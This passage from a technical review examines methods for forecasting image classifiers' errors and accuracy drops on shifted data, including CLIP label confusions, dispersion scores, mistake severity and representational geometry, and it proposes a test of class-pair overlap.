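Another reason to expect persistent confusions in models like CLIP is that some of them come from the captions. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) examined 12,605 ImageNet images, a quarter of the test set, for which CLIP ranked the right label among its top five but not first. Awkward class names were a common cause. CLIP labelled screws as "metal nail", and it tended to score "tusker" too low because the name doesn't include the word "elephant". The captions stay the same when sketches replace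 photographs, so these errors should recur on the new data. A developer could look for them by comparing the captions' representations, without any images, and fix some of them by rewording a class name.

A confusion can also persist across datasets because of the labels rather than the model. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, labelled 36 per cent of ImageNet's "laptop" images as laptops and 45 per cent as notebooks. This confusion will probably appear in any collection with both labels, and knowing about it doesn't help a developer. Wrong labels can have the opposite effect. OpenCLIP labelled 24 per cent of the "tiger cat" images as tigers, and the researchers think that about that share of the images really do show tigers. This confusion would vanish in a new test set with correct labels, even though the model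 had not changed.

Even real confusions may be easy to guess from the class names. On eight collections of satellite images, most of the common mistakes made by the image-text model in *DOFA-CLIP* (2025) were between classes that people would also struggle to tell apart or that have similar meanings, such as "mine" and "quarry" or "annual crop" and "permanent crop". Overlap is worth calculating only if it finds pairs that the names don't suggest.

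### Estimating the fall in accuracy

Forecasts of overall accuracy have done much better than this, at least for corrupted images, but forecasts based on how far the new data lie from the training data can mislead. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) show this in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. They tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 on many corrupted versions of the test set. Two versions lay almost equally far from the training data in the network's feature space (223.4 and 224.0 on a standard measure), yet accuracy was 61 per cent on one and 47 per cent on the other. Ponde and colleagues also used a distance between old and new data to compare Indian and Turkish roads, so their comparison can show that the network represents the roads differently, but not how many errors will follow.

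Xie and colleagues instead measure how well the classes stay apart on the new images. They run the unlabelled images through the network, group them by predicted label, and calculate what they call a dispersion score:

score = ln [ Σ_j m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1) ]

Here m_j is the number of images in group j, μ_j is the group's average features, μ is the average over all the images, and k is the number of classes. If there are two groups of 50 images, and each group's average is 2 units from the overall average, the score is ln(100 × 4), or 6.0. If fog reduces both distances to 1 unit, the score falls to ln(100), or 4.6.

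The dispersion score tracked accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.97 on CIFAR-10, 0.96 on CIFAR-100 and 0.97 on Tiny ImageNet across all corruptions and severities, averaged over three networks. The R² for distance from the training data was between 0.85 and 0.87. ProjNorm, a competing method that retrains the network on the new images, had a higher R² on CIFAR-100 (0.985) but took more than thirty times as long. The dispersion score also worked with as few as 50 new images, and when some classes were a hundred times as common as others.

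Surprisingly, the tightness of the groups was largely unrelated to accuracy, even though the spread within each class matters as much as the distance between classes in the normal model. This is probably because the images are grouped by predicted label. If a corrupted malamute has features similar to a husky's, the network labels it a husky, and it sits close to the other images in the husky group. A group can therefore stay tight even when many of its images are misclassified.

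The same reasoning shows a weakness in the dispersion score. In a classifier with hundreds of other classes, if a change moved every malamute into the middle of the huskies, the group centres would hardly move and the score would barely change, even though a whole class had been lost. Corruptions rarely do this, because they tend to blur many classes together. Deliberate attacks on the classifier can, and Xie and colleagues discuss them as a limitation of the score.

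The score also can't be calculated until the new data arrive, so it can't help a developer decide in advance which photographs to collect. To turn the score into an accuracy estimate, the developer must fit a line to other changed datasets whose accuracy is already known. The score also describes the whole dataset rather than each pair of classes. A version for pairs would compare the centres of two groups at a time, which is close to what DeepInspect does. Xie's approach could be extended to predict which classes will fail by running DeepInspect on unlabelled photographs from a new setting and checking afterwards which flagged pairs the network confused.

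### Mistakes between distant classes

Researchers have since asked whether a model's mistakes on familiar data can forecast its accuracy on unfamiliar data. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, argue that the kind of mistake matters more than the number. A model that labels an ostrich as a flamingo is probably using the long legs and neck, which would also appear in a painting of an ostrich. A model that labels it as a lion may be relying on the grass, which the painting might not include.

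They measure the severity of a mistake with WordNet's tree of concepts:

severity = f(right label) − f(lowest shared ancestor)

The function f is higher for more specific concepts. If f were depth in the tree, with "husky" at level 10 and "dog" at level 9, labelling a husky as a malamute would have a severity of 1. If the lowest category that includes both huskies and buses were at level 2, labelling a husky as a bus would have a severity of 8. Shi and colleagues use a measure of information instead of depth, and average the severity over only a model's mistakes on ImageNet.

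They compared 75 models, 36 trained on images with class labels and 39 trained with text. The table gives the absolute correlation between each measurement on ImageNet and accuracy on the other test sets. For the last column, they replaced WordNet with a tree built from a network's features.

| Test set | Accuracy on ImageNet | Severity, WordNet | Severity, network's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
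| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| ObjectNet | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Ordinary accuracy was the best predictor for the mildest change in the data, but the severity of a model's mistakes was a much better predictor for the others. One version of CLIP classified only 57.9 per cent of ImageNet correctly, compared with 73.3 per cent for ResNet-50, but its mistakes were milder. On ImageNet-R, it classified 56 per cent correctly, compared with 36 per cent for ResNet-50.

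The advantage comes largely from mixing two families of models. Within either family, ImageNet accuracy was a good predictor for most of the test sets. The models trained with text do better on changed images than their ImageNet accuracy suggests, perhaps because their training data were more varied. Any measurement that separates the two families will therefore appear to predict errors well. ImageNet-A also favours the text models because it consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong.

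The last column bears on overlap. Shi and colleagues built the tree by averaging a network's features for each class and sorting the classes into two groups, then four, and so on up to 512. Classes that stay in the same group for longer have more similar features. They built a tree from each of the 75 models, and the correlations with accuracy changed little between trees. Overlap measured in one network can therefore be used to grade other networks' mistakes, without a dictionary.

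Unexpectedly, though, this measure predicts fewer errors on changed data for a model that confuses overlapping classes than for one that confuses classes with little in common. Shi and colleagues even encouraged likeness between related classes by training decision layers to assign some probability to the right label's neighbours. In six networks, this raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1 to 6 percentage points without lowering it on ImageNet.

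### Effective dimension and utility

New classes are the hardest change to forecast because the network has never had to recognise them. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, March 2026) looks for warning signs in how a network represents its old classes. The researchers compare these signs to cholesterol, which doctors used to anticipate heart disease before they understood its role.

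They treat the penultimate features of each class as a cloud of points. To measure how easily the clouds separate, they project them onto a small number of random directions and check whether a flat boundary can still divide them. The smallest number of directions at which this works at least half the time is N_crit, and they derive a formula for it:

N_crit = P D / [Ψ (1 + 1/R²)]

P is the number of classes. R, the effective radius, is the spread within a class relative to its centre. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which the images of a class vary, with most weight on the images that matter for drawing the boundary. Ψ, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses the variation within a class without making the classes easier to separate. If P is 2, D is 10, R is 1 and Ψ is 0.9, then N_crit is 20/1.8, or about 11. Halving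 D to 5 halves N_crit, so classes with a lower dimension are easier to tell apart.

That ease may leave a network overspecialised. A network that only has to separate animals from vehicles could succeed with little more than a feature for wheels, which would not help it tell two breeds of dog apart. After testing many candidate measures, Chou and colleagues suggested that a low dimension and a low utility indicate such overspecialisation.

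The researchers trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the random starting point and the training algorithm. Every network classified more than 99 per cent of its training images and between 88 and 95 per cent of the test images correctly. They then froze the features, trained a new decision layer for the 100 different classes of CIFAR-100, and measured its accuracy.

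Networks with almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed widely on the new classes. The conference poster by Chou and colleagues reports correlations for five architectures. Accuracy on the new classes had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with effective dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 with accuracy on CIFAR-10. Utility was also a good predictor, and the results were similar when the new classes came from ImageNet. The networks that had compressed their old classes most strongly did worse on new ones. Harun and colleagues found the same tendency when comparing layers within a single network rather than different networks.

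Comparing networks by dimension is useful only when they have learned their original task about equally well, because untrained networks with random weights have a very high dimension but perform badly.

### Twenty pairs of published weights

The researchers then tried their measures on 20 architectures from the software library PyTorch, which offers two sets of trained weights for each. The second set, v2, is always more accurate on ImageNet, so a developer would normally choose it. Chou and colleagues predicted that whichever set had both the higher dimension and the higher utility would do better on new classes, and made no prediction if either difference was within the margin of error. They tested the predictions on nine collections of images, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions, with a new decision layer for each.

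The effect was large for one small network from the RegNet family. Its v2 weights raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.0 to 79.7 per cent but had a lower dimension (9.2 against 11.4) and a lower utility. They also reduced accuracy on cars from 54 to 40 per cent and on aircraft from 40 to 23 per cent.

Overall, Chou and colleagues report that 73.02 per cent of their predictions (92 of 126) were right, compared with 37.22 per cent for choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy. They say the predictions cover 15 architectures and nine collections, which would make 135, but their table lists only 14 architectures, which makes 126. The poster includes the missing one, a ResNeXt network for which five of nine predictions were right. Adding it gives 97 of 135, or 71.9 per cent, so the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

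The figure of 37.22 per cent for ImageNet accuracy appears to cover all 20 architectures, including those for which the measures made no prediction, because it matches 67 out of 180 comparisons. On the 126 comparisons in the table, the more accurate weights won only 40 times, or 32 per cent, so accuracy was an even worse guide there. A much simpler rule, always choosing v1, would have been right 85 times, or 67 per cent. The measures beat this rule by seven comparisons, all from Wide ResNet, the only listed architecture for which they favoured v2.

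The 126 comparisons are also far from independent. Eight of the 14 architectures belong to the RegNet family, where 58 of 72 predictions were right. For the three vision transformers, a newer design, only 12 of 27 were right. Other measures of how compressed the classes are, alone or in pairs, scored between 62 and 76 per cent, so these results give no particular reason to prefer effective dimension and utility. The study makes a good case that high accuracy on ImageNet can conceal overspecialised features, but a weaker case that developers can use these two measures to choose weights.

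The forecast also applies only while the features stay frozen. When the researchers retrained whole networks on flowers and cars, the v1 and v2 weights ended up performing similarly, though v1 sometimes learned faster at the start.

When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images from the same ten classes, the measures lost their advantage. Ordinary test accuracy best predicted how the networks did, although it was not completely reliable. Developers who expect fog or blur should therefore look at test accuracy first, while those who plan to reuse the features for a new task should look at how strongly the network has compressed its classes.

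Neither result identifies which class pairs will fail. For the ImageNet networks, the researchers calculated dimension and utility on two classes at a time, using 50 images of each, but averaged the values over 100 random draws. A follow-up study could easily keep each pair's values and compare them with that pair's errors on corrupted images.

### A decisive test

To test whether overlap forecasts particular confusions, researchers would have to rank the class pairs before anyone looked at the changed data. Tagade and Rumbelow worked in this order, but for only one pair, mortarboards and gowns. In a larger test, researchers could measure overlap for all 499,500 pairs of ImageNet classes in several networks, publish the rankings, and only then collect the errors on new images.

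Researchers should test whether overlap predicts the rise in each pair's confusion rate after the data change, rather than the rate itself. If a network confuses two breeds of dog 15 per cent of the time both before and after the change, a ranking that put them first has not predicted any effect of the change. Researchers should also count the images of other classes that receive either label, because the network's association of baseballs with sharks first caused an error on an image of a whale.

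A test of overlap would compare it with two other predictors, the original confusion matrix and semantic similarity measured with WordNet or a text model. The soft version of the confusion matrix is preferable because most cells of the ordinary one are empty. All three predictors would rank malamutes and huskies near the top, so comparing their complete rankings would mostly measure how well they predict the pairs on which they agree. A more informative test would pick pairs with high overlap, almost no soft confusion and unrelated meanings, and match each with a control pair that is similar in the last two respects but has ordinary overlap. With 200 pairs in each group, if confusion rose markedly for 20 of the high-overlap pairs and 4 of the controls, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.001).

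The test would need more images than existing collections offer. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 per class, but a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of an error that affects 2 per cent of a class's images requires 150 images. That comes to 150,000 if the chosen pairs involve all 1,000 classes. Researchers could also split the new images in half and check how well the errors in one half predict those in the other. If the halves agree poorly, the measured errors are too noisy for even a perfect forecast to score well.

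Faulty labels could distort the comparison in either direction, as the laptops and the tiger cats show. The comparison should therefore leave out duplicate classes, and the sorting program of Peychev and colleagues could set aside answers that are wrong only according to the label. The program also has a category for predictions of something that often appears with the object but is missing from the picture, which should include errors like predicting a gown when there is none. ImageNet-A would be a poor test set, since its photographs were chosen because a network got them wrong.

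A test would need to report results separately for corruptions, new surroundings and drawings. The normal model suggests that overlap will forecast errors best for corruptions, which affect many classes in a similar way, and worst where the change affects only a few pairs. If the soft confusion matrix forecasts errors as well as overlap does in all three cases, a developer doesn't need to look inside the network to forecast them. Overlap would be useful if it identified in advance pairs with unrelated names, like the shark and the baseball, that the network confuses in new photographs but not in the original test set.
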